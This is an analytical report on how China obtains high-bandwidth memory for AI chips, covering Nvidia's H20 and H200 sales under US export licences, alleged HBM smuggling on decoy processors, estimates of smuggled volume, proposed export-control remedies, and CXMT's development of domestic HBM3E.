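Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to a summary of its earnings call by the software company VectorShift. That is about 4,000 chips. Nvidia blamed the low sales on geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. BIS followed with a rule in January 2026 under which it would consider applications case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The rule limited exports of each chip to half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and exporters had to certify that sales to China would not reduce supply for American buyers. In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the Institute for Progress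 estimates that the limit would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s, and it expects nearly all orders to be for that chip rather than AMD's.

Exporters must also have an independent laboratory test each product's computing power, memory bandwidth and memory capacity, according to All About Industries' *H200 in China*. Nvidia's chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, but under the arrangement they pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff, before going on to China.

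### What reached China in 2026

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But on 14 July he told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

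Beijing was holding up the chips because it wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. That July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for running them. This puts much of the decode work, which needs memory bandwidth most, on Chinese chips, for which HBM is hardest to get.

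The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Chinese companies can still use chips in data centres abroad, but the memory in those chips does not enter China.

Nvidia does not publish the number of H200s it has sold to China, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that the chips brought in less than 1% of $89 billion in revenue in the quarter to 26 July. In the following quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The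 Institute for Progress puts the price of an H200 for Chinese buyers at about $27,000. The table uses that price for the H200 and $12,300 for the H20.

| Chips | Approximate number | Equivalent in 16 GB stacks |
|---|---|---|
| H20s sold, quarter to April 2025 | 370,000 | 2.2 million |
| H20s sold, quarter to October 2025 | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| H200s sold, quarter to July 2026 | under 33,000 | under 290,000 |
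| H200s sold, quarter to October 2026 | 89,000 | 780,000 |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 5.3 million |

The four rows of sales add up to about 3.3 million stacks, a quarter of the 2024 stockpile. Two thirds of those stacks were in H20s sold before the April 2025 restriction. The total excludes AMD's chips and probably includes some H200s that are outside the mainland.

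The figure of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong comes from two unnamed people quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. It is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, the chips would cost about $16 billion, five times Nvidia's reported H200 sales to China. Nvidia may still own many of them, or middlemen may have bought them through sales that Nvidia recorded elsewhere. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of them also arrived in under four months. The figure is within the limit set by the US licences if all ten approved buyers are allowed 100,000 chips each.

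According to the same report, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and small quantities had arrived by indirect routes. Demand far exceeded these deliveries. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast, but that is weak evidence that they won't resume, because in August it had forecast none for the quarter in which it went on to sell $2.4 billion. Those sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

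Chinese companies are also buying chips without HBM. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules. Nvidia's RTX Pro cards use GDDR7 memory instead of HBM, so these orders would not add to China's HBM supply.

### Whether the sales undo the memory ban

Opponents of the sales argue that China wants HBM to run AI models, and that an H200 does this better than a loose stack. AI Frontiers points out that the H200 gives Chinese companies more memory bandwidth than any domestic chip, without the need to import stacks. The Institute for Progress estimates that if Nvidia sold all the H200s the rule allows, Chinese AI labs would have access to about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026. On this view, it makes little sense to deny Huawei the memory for its 910C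 while selling its customers a better chip with more memory.

Supporters of the sales can answer that BIS banned HBM sales to slow China's own production of advanced AI chips, and that an H200 does not help Huawei make such chips. The H200's memory is attached to an Nvidia processor and works only through Nvidia's software. A company that builds its systems on that software also has a reason to keep buying from Nvidia.

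Moving the memory from a working H200 to an Ascend would make no commercial sense. An H200 has six stacks, so at $27,000 a chip a buyer would pay $4,500 for each, even if all six survived removal. That is about thirty times the roughly $150 a stack implied by AI Frontiers' valuation of Samsung's last shipments before the ban, though those shipments were of older memory. The gap is wider in mainland China, where buyers pay over $100,000 per H200 as part of a server. Owners of dead or obsolete chips, however, lose nothing by having the stacks removed.

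The reply about Huawei's production is therefore sound, but the claim that H200 sales would hold Huawei back is weaker. Imports can take sales from Huawei only if they leave it with chips it cannot sell. The 910C was sold out in August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, imported H200s add to China's computing power and take very few sales from Huawei. Imports could hold Huawei back more later, if its output catches up with demand and Chinese developers prefer to stay with Nvidia's software.

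Nvidia's sales to China leave the memory ban's effect on Chinese chipmaking mostly intact but work against its wider aim of limiting Chinese AI. The damage to that aim has been modest. Nvidia sold China at most about 120,000 H200s up to October, less than a tenth of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Sales have been this low mainly because of Beijing, which could release several hundred thousand more chips from Hong Kong at any time.

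### The effect on world supply

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have all said their HBM capacity for 2026 is sold out, so a stack that goes into an H200 for China is not available for another chip. The H200 uses six 8-high HBM3E stacks, and Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight of the same stacks, so the Institute for Progress calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is much more powerful, American customers would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

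This calculation assumes that memory makers cannot raise their output of HBM3E. Samsung plans to expand its HBM capacity by nearly 50% by the end of 2026, but mainly for HBM4. SK Hynix and Micron make the DRAM dies for HBM3E and HBM4 on the same production processes, so a large Chinese order could eventually reduce the supply of HBM4 as well. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. Filling those orders would take 12 million stacks, nearly as many as the 2024 stockpile, and the memory would be two generations newer.

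The memory in H200s that Nvidia had already built was no longer available for other chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 of these H200s in stock in late 2025, and American customers were buying few of them. Selling them to China would do little harm to American buyers unless some wanted them at the price charged in China. BIS would need confidential order data to find out whether any did, and its rule does not specify how officials should judge whether a sale takes chips from American customers.

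Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s in early 2026, then reportedly paused production in March while it waited for Beijing's approval. Those chips used 1.5 million HBM stacks, enough for nearly 190,000 B200s. If they are among the H200s in Hong Kong, neither American nor Chinese customers can now use that memory.

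## Smuggled and salvaged memory, 2025 to 2026

Since the ban, Korean HBM has also reached China attached to weak processors that nobody meant to use. Workshops there remove the memory and sell it, mostly to Huawei's customers. SemiAnalysis described the practice in 2025, and smugglers told reporters in 2026 that it was spreading. Nobody has published a count of the stacks. Epoch AI has estimated the volume from two companies' revenue, but the result depends heavily on a guess about the price.

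### The allegations about CoAsia and Faraday

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues alleged that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only distributor of HBM in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms. They said Faraday then had a packaging company, SPIL, put the memory beside a cheap logic die, and shipped the packages to China. They thought the packages were made to come apart easily so that Chinese buyers could recover the memory stacks.

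Patel and colleagues' main public evidence was a sharp rise in CoAsia's revenue in early 2025, just after the ban took effect. The timing fits the allegation, but revenue figures do not show what a company sold or where the goods went. They also described the shipments as technically allowed, so they were accusing the companies of using a gap in the rule rather than breaking it.

Faraday denied breaching export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that it was "impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering". That may be nearly true of packages made to be durable, but the packages in question were allegedly designed to be taken apart.

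In September 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that the two companies' revenue had returned to normal. They believed that exposing the flow had stopped it, but warned that HBM might still be entering China by other routes. AI Frontiers repeated this judgement in February 2026 but noted that the incentive to smuggle remained, since Korean stacks were much better and far more plentiful than Chinese ones. The two companies' revenue could not show whether others had taken over the trade.

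### The report of November 2026

The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a similar technique that had begun to spread among smugglers, which Stan (2026) summarises in *HBM smuggling*. One smuggler owns a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for data centres but give the firm a reason to order HBM. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to the processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong declared as processors. Couriers and commuters carry them into mainland China, where technicians remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

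This account concerns HBM3E, whereas the 2025 allegations concerned HBM2E. If the account is right, smugglers can now supply memory for Huawei's newer chips, which need faster memory than the stockpile left over from 2024.

Most of the buyers are Huawei customers, according to *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* (서, 2026), a Korean newspaper's account of the same report. People familiar with Huawei's supply chain said the company had told some customers that a large share of its next flagship chips, the Ascend 960DT, would carry Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Huawei has also asked some customers to find the memory themselves.

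One smuggler complained that several competitors were now using the same route. He expected South Korea and the United States to enforce the rules more strictly and planned to sell most of his stake in his company in 2027.

### How strong the evidence is

Several news organisations covered these claims in early November, but they were all retelling The Information's report, so their coverage does not corroborate it. TechRadar notes that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Stan adds that The Information called the full extent of the smuggling unclear.

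The dealers' account of the method is more credible than what they imply about its scale. SemiAnalysis had described nearly the same method 18 months earlier, drawing partly on company accounts. The rule does have the gap, and the prices give people a strong reason to use it. But a dealer sees only a small part of the market and may exaggerate demand to attract buyers or investors.

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both statements could be true even if the smugglers' account is accurate, because in that account the Korean companies sell to a chip designer outside China and other people move the memory from there. The denials are therefore weak evidence about how much memory reaches China, and they don't show how carefully the two companies check whether a customer's processor has any use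 for such fast memory.

A teardown could provide much better evidence. The 2024 stockpile was largely HBM2E, so Korean HBM3E inside a new Ascend would almost certainly have entered China some other way. It could still have come from a dismantled Nvidia chip, though the date of manufacture might help rule that out. Huawei's statements are unlikely to settle the matter, because the company has not named the source of the HBM it ships under its own brand (Downing, 2026, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*).

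### Estimating volume from revenue

Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled HBM from the monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday publish. It attributes all revenue above a normal baseline to smuggled HBM, then divides that revenue by an assumed price of $15 per GB. It also assumes that 80% of the memory goes to Huawei, in line with Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production.

For 2026 this gives enough memory for 80,000 of the smaller Ascend 950DTs, which have 96 GB each. If Epoch AI used the same 80% packaging yield as for the 910C, the excess revenue must have been about $180 million:

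$180 million ÷ $15 per GB = 12 million GB

12 million GB × 80% to Huawei × 80% yield ÷ 96 GB = 80,000 chips

Twelve million GB equals 500,000 stacks of 24 GB. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is larger, enough for about 150,000 910Cs. By the same reasoning, that implies $450 million of excess revenue and 30 million GB, or about 1.9 million 16 GB stacks, roughly a seventh of the 2024 stockpile.

Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and says readers should treat it as a scenario. The assumed price of $15 per GB is one of its weakest parts. At that price, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which is consistent with a Shenzhen broker's account that a unit of HBM3E cost several hundred dollars in late 2025. But the same broker put the price at about $4,000 in November 2026, or $167 per GB for a 24 GB stack. If the excess revenue stays the same, a higher price means fewer stacks.

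| Assumed price per GB | Price of a 24 GB stack | Stacks smuggled in 2026 | 950DTs Huawei could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $360 | 500,000 | 80,000 |
| $30 | $720 | 250,000 | 40,000 |
| $60 | $1,440 | 125,000 | 20,000 |
| $167 | $4,000 | 45,000 | 7,200 |

The last row is probably too low. A distributor sells the memory at the start of the chain, while the broker's $4,000 is the price at the end. By then smugglers, couriers and workshops have taken their share and some stacks have broken. Prices were also lower earlier in the year. The distributor's price was more likely in the middle of the table, which would cut Epoch AI's figure for 2026 by half or more.

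For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate may instead be too low. It assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, but SemiAnalysis identified it as HBM2E, which is cheaper. AI Frontiers' valuation of Samsung's last shipments before the ban works out to about $9 per GB. At that price, $450 million would have bought about 50 million GB, enough for some 250,000 910Cs.

Excess revenue is also a poor measure of smuggling. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that DRAM prices rose 50% in the last quarter of 2025, which would have raised a memory distributor's revenue even if it sold no more chips than before. If Faraday bought its memory from CoAsia, adding the two companies' excess revenue would count the same stacks twice. But the method leaves out every stack that went through another company, including any ordered by the design firm in The Information's report. The true volume could be several times higher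 or lower than Epoch AI's figure.

### What a price of $4,000 implies

An AI chip typically uses six to eight stacks of HBM3E, so its memory would cost $24,000 to $32,000 at current Chinese prices. The smaller Ascend 950DT has only four stacks, but they would still cost $16,000, and Epoch AI assumes that the whole chip sells for about $20,000. Smuggled HBM3E therefore makes sense only for buyers who would pay well above that price for a finished Ascend.

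HBM3E must be much cheaper outside China than the $4,000 per stack that the Shenzhen broker charges. At that price, six loose stacks would cost $24,000, nearly as much as the $27,000 that licensed Chinese buyers pay for a whole H200, which contains six stacks. Nvidia could not make a good profit on the H200 at $27,000 if it paid anything like $4,000 per stack.

A gap this wide suggests that the ban is still making HBM scarce in China, with too little getting through to meet demand. If smuggling were easy, sellers would undercut one another until the Chinese price was only slightly above the foreign one. Instead, the Chinese price rose roughly tenfold in a year, even as new smugglers entered the business.

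Breakage explains some of the gap. If a smuggler paid $700 for a stack and only one in four survived removal, each usable stack would cost $2,800 before any other expense. Those losses also mean more memory leaves South Korea than reaches Chinese chips. The worldwide HBM shortage has probably raised prices too, so the ban does not account for the whole increase.

The price depends on demand as well as supply, so it cannot show how many stacks get through. Chinese demand for HBM probably jumped in 2026 as Huawei's stockpile ran down, so the price could have risen even if smuggling grew quickly. A price of $4,000 a stack is compatible with either 50,000 or 500,000 stacks a year. The larger number would cost $2 billion, which is a lot for a smuggling trade but not for Chinese internet companies that once had $16 billion of H20s on order. The $4,000 figure is also only one broker's quote, and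 large buyers may pay less.

Very large volumes are unlikely, however. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it. This would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB, which Epoch AI calls a very conservative price, and more than $440 billion at $167 per GB. A flow that big would lower the price, but it would also require a large share of the world's HBM, and the Korean makers would almost certainly notice.

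### Proposed remedies

BIS could close the gap by controlling packages according to the memory in them. If it applied the density ceiling from License Exception HBM to memory inside finished packages, only products with slower HBM2 could still be exported to China without a licence. Companies that sell China networking chips and other specialised processors with fast memory would have to wait for licences and would lose some customers to Chinese suppliers.

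A narrower test would compare a package's memory bandwidth with its computing power. Nvidia's H20 has unusually fast memory for its processor, at about 1.7 GB/s for each point of its score on the US performance measure. A processor scoring 1,440 with eight HBM3E stacks would have about 6.7 GB/s per point. A limit between the two would stop the most obvious decoys and leave most AI processors to the existing rules. It would still catch some networking chips, which move a lot of data but do little arithmetic, so BIS would need to exempt established products.

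If Samsung and SK Hynix recorded who bought each numbered stack, investigators who found one in an Ascend chip could identify its first buyer. The makers and packaging companies would have to keep records for millions of stacks, and chip designers might object to revealing their customers. Tracing would not stop a first shipment, but smugglers depend on repeat orders, so identifying the buyer even months later could end the supply.

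AI Frontiers proposes measures that would burden lawful trade less. BIS would warn chipmakers and packaging companies to watch for HBM attached so that it is easy to remove, and investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules. Congress would raise the agency's budget by 60% to $303 million and pay whistleblowers out of the penalties, as the proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act provides. Rewards are well suited to exposing this smuggling because it involves so many people. Engineers at a packaging company can see that a design makes no commercial sense, and one of the smugglers already worries that too many people know the route.

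Patel and colleagues argue that the United States also needs South Korea's help, because most of the memory comes from there. Samsung and SK Hynix have their own reasons to cooperate. According to 서, after TSMC's chips turned up in a Huawei product in 2024, the US government investigated TSMC and ordered it to stop exporting AI chips to China. Before selling HBM to a small chip designer, the Korean makers could ask for the chip's specifications and the names of the designer's customers. Their capacity for 2026 is sold out, so they would lose almost nothing by refusing a doubtful order. Such checks would make it harder for honest start-ups without a sales record to get memory.

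## CXMT's route from ordinary DRAM to HBM3E

Chinese chip designers would hardly need smuggled memory if CXMT could sell them enough HBM. The company has become a serious competitor in memory for phones and computers, but its HBM has fallen behind schedule. In late 2026 it was reportedly about to start producing HBM3E, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked.

### Technology from a bankrupt German company

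Zhu Yiming, a former Silicon Valley engineer who had founded the Chinese flash-memory company GigaDevice, started CXMT in 2016 with the city government of Hefei. GigaDevice designs chips but does not manufacture them, so Zhu had neither a DRAM cell design nor a manufacturing process. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces CXMT's first technology to Qimonda, Europe's leading DRAM maker until it went bankrupt in January 2009.

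A subsidiary of a Canadian patent firm bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications in 2015, and licensed a large set of DRAM patents to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT's leaders also claimed to have 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. CXMT's most important gain was a compact memory cell. In every DRAM cell, a transistor connects the capacitor to a data wire, and a second wire, the wordline, switches the transistor on. Qimonda had sunk the wordline into a trench in the silicon, which reduced leakage and cut the cell's area from 8F² to 6F², where F is the half-pitch. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now use the same basic layout.

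CXMT also hired people who knew how to turn such a design into a product. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies, joined as a consultant. Ping Er-xuan, who leads CXMT's assessment of future technology, had worked at Micron and Applied Materials. Dozens of Korean engineers have reportedly worked at CXMT, and South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to the company. Wang and colleagues think this expertise mattered more in the long run than the patents, which expire. CXMT paid these people directly and Qimonda no longer existed, so no partner could stop working with it, as UMC had with Jinhua.

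### Process generations without EUV

CXMT started with DDR4 for computers and LPDDR4X, its low-power equivalent for phones, then moved to DDR5 and LPDDR5. According to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*, it announced mass production of DDR5 in 2024 but ran into heat problems in early 2025 and had to redo its photomasks, the templates for printing circuits. Reports from China later put the DDR5 yield above 80%.

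In August 2026 CXMT announced mass production of LPDDR6, the newest phone memory, which first appeared in a folding phone from Xiaomi. This put CXMT level with the leading memory makers, at least in this product. TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026) notes that Samsung had not yet given a date for mass-producing its own LPDDR6. SK Hynix planned to begin shipping in the second half of the year.

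CXMT's manufacturing process is less advanced. A process generation is a complete recipe for making a wafer, and each new generation usually has smaller memory cells, so a wafer holds more memory. The industry calls its recent generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. CXMT numbers its own generations, and Wang and colleagues match them to the industry's.

| CXMT generation | Nearest industry generation | Status in late 2026 |
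|---|---|---|
| G4 | 1z | Most of the year's output |
| G5 | 1a | In mass production |
| G6 | – | Engineering samples verified |

When CXMT announced mass production of G5 in September, it claimed that G5 was comparable with the most advanced processes in the industry (Li, 2026, *CXMT closes in on DRAM leaders with G5 process breakthrough*). That claim is generous if G5 matches 1a, since SK Hynix developed its LPDDR6 on 1c, two generations later. Information about G6's status comes from CXMT's own account to investors, as summarised in *长鑫科技业绩会回应新工艺、长期供货协议、业绩预期等问题* (张, 2026).

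CXMT cannot buy EUV machines, so it relies on immersion DUV. The smallest half-pitch a machine can print in one exposure is, at best, a quarter of the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can use:

Immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = about 36 nanometres

EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = about 10 nanometres

The cell area TechInsights measured in CXMT's DDR5 implies a half-pitch of about 18 nanometres, half the smallest that immersion DUV can print in one exposure.

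Multipatterning closes this gap. Engineers print temporary lines at the wider spacing, coat them with a thin film, and etch away the film except on the sides of the lines. Removing the temporary lines leaves twice as many lines of film at half the spacing. Another exposure cuts the lines to length. Repeating the film steps halves the spacing again, to about 9 nanometres at best, so CXMT can keep shrinking its cells for a while without EUV. Micron made its 1a generation this way.

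Every extra step takes machine time and gives a die another chance to fail. If multipatterning added 100 steps and each ruined one die in a thousand, only about 90% of dies would survive those steps (0.999¹⁰⁰). Small errors in film thickness also make the lines unevenly spaced, which can ruin a die even when every step seems to have worked.

Wang and colleagues estimate that DDR5 costs CXMT over 30% more per bit than it costs the three leaders. They suspect that G4 yields were still below the 85% to 90% normal for a mature process of that generation. Multipatterning probably explains only part of this, because CXMT also has less experience. CXMT's president, Cao Kanyu, said in November that its costs were falling as yields improved, according to 郑 (2026), *直击长鑫业绩说明会*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai.

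CXMT is also working on a cell that takes up less space at the same half-pitch. 赵 (2026), in *长鑫科技官宣，重大突破*, describes the company's 4F² design, in which the transistor stands upright instead of lying flat. At an 18-nanometre half-pitch, this would shrink the cell by a third, from 1,944 square nanometres to 1,296. CXMT plans to give customers samples of the first 4F² server modules at the end of 2026.

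Micron's president sees no practical benefit in the 4F² cell. Yicai reported in October that Micron had studied the idea for 20 years and found no workable way to keep shrinking it. CXMT replied that companies with different equipment and patents make different choices. That is a fair answer, because saving space without finer lithography matters more to a company that cannot buy EUV machines. But samples will not show whether CXMT can make the new cell at a good yield.

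### Why a DDR5 die is not an HBM die

HBM does not require the finest lithography. Leading makers often used established processes for HBM2E and HBM3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. CXMT's G4 process is therefore advanced enough in principle, but the company cannot simply stack its DDR5 dies.

A DDR5 die usually exchanges data through 4, 8 or 16 pins, while an HBM3 stack has 1,024, so each HBM die needs far more parallel wiring to carry data from its cells to the TSVs. The TSVs also take up space, and designers leave a gap around each one because the copper strains the silicon and affects nearby transistors. As a result, an HBM die is larger than a DDR5 die with the same amount of memory. CXMT has reportedly transferred its base-die technology to contract manufacturers, including Nexchip, a foundry backed by the Hefei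 authorities.

Heat is a greater problem in a stack than in the DDR5 that gave CXMT trouble in early 2025, which had much more room to cool. Heat from the lower dies has to escape through the ones above, and the stack sits right beside a hot processor. DRAM cells lose their charge faster as they warm up, so the memory has to refresh them more often, which uses power and leaves less time for reading data.

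HBM is also harder to test. A maker can sell a slow DDR5 die as a cheaper product, but a slow die in an HBM stack limits the speed of the whole stack of eight or twelve. The maker needs to find weak dies on the wafer, before stacking them. The contacts that will join the dies are too small and numerous for ordinary test probes, so engineers test the dies through a limited number of larger pads. Some faults appear only at full speed in the finished stack, when it is too late to replace the die.

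Wang and colleagues model CXMT's yield at 35% for HBM3 dies and 70% for the later steps that turn good dies into 8-high stacks. That gives an overall yield of about 25%. The larger die accounts for only a small part of the difference from DDR5. If defects fall at random, yield declines exponentially with area. CXMT's DDR5 die measures 67 square millimetres and reportedly yields 80%, so a 110 mm² HBM die with the same density of defects would yield:

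0.80^(110 ÷ 67) = about 69%

Most of the remaining drop, from 69% to 35%, must come from the stricter demands on an HBM die, unless the reported 80% was too optimistic. CXMT therefore needs better circuit designs and tighter control of how its cells behave when hot, as well as a cleaner factory.

### The HBM record, 2024 to 2026

CXMT's HBM is much harder to check than its LPDDR6, which is in phones that anyone can buy. The company says very little about its HBM. TrendForce reports that in September 2026 CXMT's general manager, Zhao Lun, told investors only that the company would keep developing HBM in line with its roadmap. Most other information comes from unnamed sources.

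The first claim that CXMT was mass-producing HBM came in 2024, when Tom's Hardware, citing DigiTimes, reported that the company was already making HBM2, about two years earlier than expected. The report gave no yield, and CXMT's accounts suggest that any output was small. DDR and LPDDR brought in about 99% of its 2025 revenue of $8.6 billion, leaving at most about $90 million for HBM. At the $15 per GB that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory, that would be about 360,000 stacks of 16 GB, less than 3% of the 2024 stockpile.

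In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners. CXMT aimed to start mass production in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. Some reports put its yield close to Samsung's. Samples show that a company can make working stacks, but they reveal little about yield because the company can pick them from among many failures.

By mid-2026 the HBM3 schedule had slipped. *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba) relays a ZDNet Korea report that CXMT had ordered only enough supplies for a sample run. An industry source thought mass production that year was unlikely. Supply orders are better evidence than a target date because a factory has to buy materials before it starts mass production. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to make 8-high HBM3 reliably. They thought the company might skip HBM3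 and focus on HBM3E, since customers would want faster memory by 2027.

In July, *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reported that US controls had blocked CXMT's access to HBM tools and that the company was therefore turning to custom 3D DRAM, a possible move away from standard HBM. But within weeks, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities.

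Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes CXMT's HBM3E production as risk production, meaning that it makes chips before customers have approved them. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory and could use it in products as early as 2027. CXMT had therefore reached the HBM3E trial stage earlier than the 2025 schedule implied, even though HBM3 was late.

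On 28 October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gave the first yield figures, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Popa's summary of the report in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026), 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. It had sent customers a standard version and one with changes meant to improve the yield.

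It is unclear from the account whether the yield includes all losses or only those in stacking. If it includes all of them, it is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues had modelled for HBM3, though they expected a lower yield for HBM3E. If it includes only stacking losses, about 84% of CXMT's dies must survive stacking for a quarter of its 8-high stacks to work. To match SK Hynix's 70% yield, CXMT would need about 96% to survive, which means cutting its losses from roughly one die in six to one in 23. At 84% survival, only about one 12-high stack in eight would work.

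One of Reuters' sources also said that the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. If that refers to bandwidth, a stack might deliver little more than 819 GB/s. At that rate, four stacks would supply about 3.3 TB/s, less than the 4 TB/s that Huawei's smaller Ascend 950DT needs.

In early December 2026, CXMT was still within the two-month period for starting limited production, but there was no public confirmation that it had begun. Downing found no Chinese company producing HBM in volume in late November. The evidence suggests that CXMT can make HBM3E samples and trial batches. Its HBM2 may have gone further, but the only evidence is one early report and a very small share of revenue.

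### How CXMT paid for its development

Hefei provided 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase of the project. CXMT made its first annual profit only in 2025, and even then its accumulated losses were 36.65 billion yuan, more than $5 billion. Unlike most private funds, Hefei's funds did not have to return their investors' money within a set period, and they kept investing through nearly a decade of losses.

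CXMT's shares began trading on Shanghai's STAR Market on 27 July 2026, and the company's value passed 3.28 trillion yuan, about $490 billion. 金融界's *投资长鑫“账面收益三十多倍”，曹斌：朱一明是当之无愧的“中国存储教父* (2026) puts Hefei's stake at 36.79% and its paper gain on the investment at more than 1.2 trillion yuan.

CXMT planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan from the share sale, with 20.5 billion going to production lines and process upgrades and 9 billion to DRAM research. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus, but TrendForce cites a Phoenix News report that HBM and its packaging were priorities for the research money. Both could be right, because "advanced DRAM research" can include HBM. CXMT also had a reason not to advertise HBM plans while the US government was debating whether to list the company.

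The disagreement matters less now because CXMT's profits are much larger than the sums involved. 每日经济新闻's *长鑫科技：2026年前三季度净利润1320.4亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (2026) reports a net profit of 132 billion yuan, about $20 billion, for the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter, CXMT earned 54.4 billion yuan, nearly twice what it had planned to spend from the share sale.

Most of this comes from high prices. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped 11% more memory than in the quarter before, but its average price rose by 57%. By the third quarter its gross margin had reached 89.5% (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). Cao attributes the shortage to AI demand and to how the largest makers have divided their capacity. They have moved many of their wafers to HBM, which left less ordinary DRAM for everyone else, so CXMT has profited from the HBM boom while selling little HBM itself.

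These profits could shrink quickly. CXMT's costs per bit are higher than its rivals', so a fall in prices would hurt it sooner. Profit growth has already slowed. 郑 reports that CXMT's third-quarter profit was only 3% higher than the second quarter's.

### HBM or ordinary DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. Wang and colleagues say that ordinary DRAM earns CXMT a much better margin than HBM. Even for established makers, a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides about three times as much memory as a wafer of HBM, and CXMT's poor HBM yields widen that gap. The table assumes 300-millimetre wafers, 2 GB per die, and the yields given earlier.

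| | DDR5 | 8-high HBM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Die area (square millimetres) | 67 | 110 |
| Dies per wafer | about 970 | about 580 |
| Working dies | 80% | 35% |
| Yield after the dies are made | – | 70% |
| Usable memory per wafer | about 1,550 GB | about 280 GB |

A wafer of DDR5 thus gives CXMT about five and a half times as much memory to sell. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's third-quarter revenue was $17.8 billion. If its factories processed 300,000 wafers a month, each wafer brought in about $20,000. To match that, an HBM wafer with 18 working stacks would have to earn about $1,100 per stack, or $70 per GB, plus enough to cover the extra cost of stacking.

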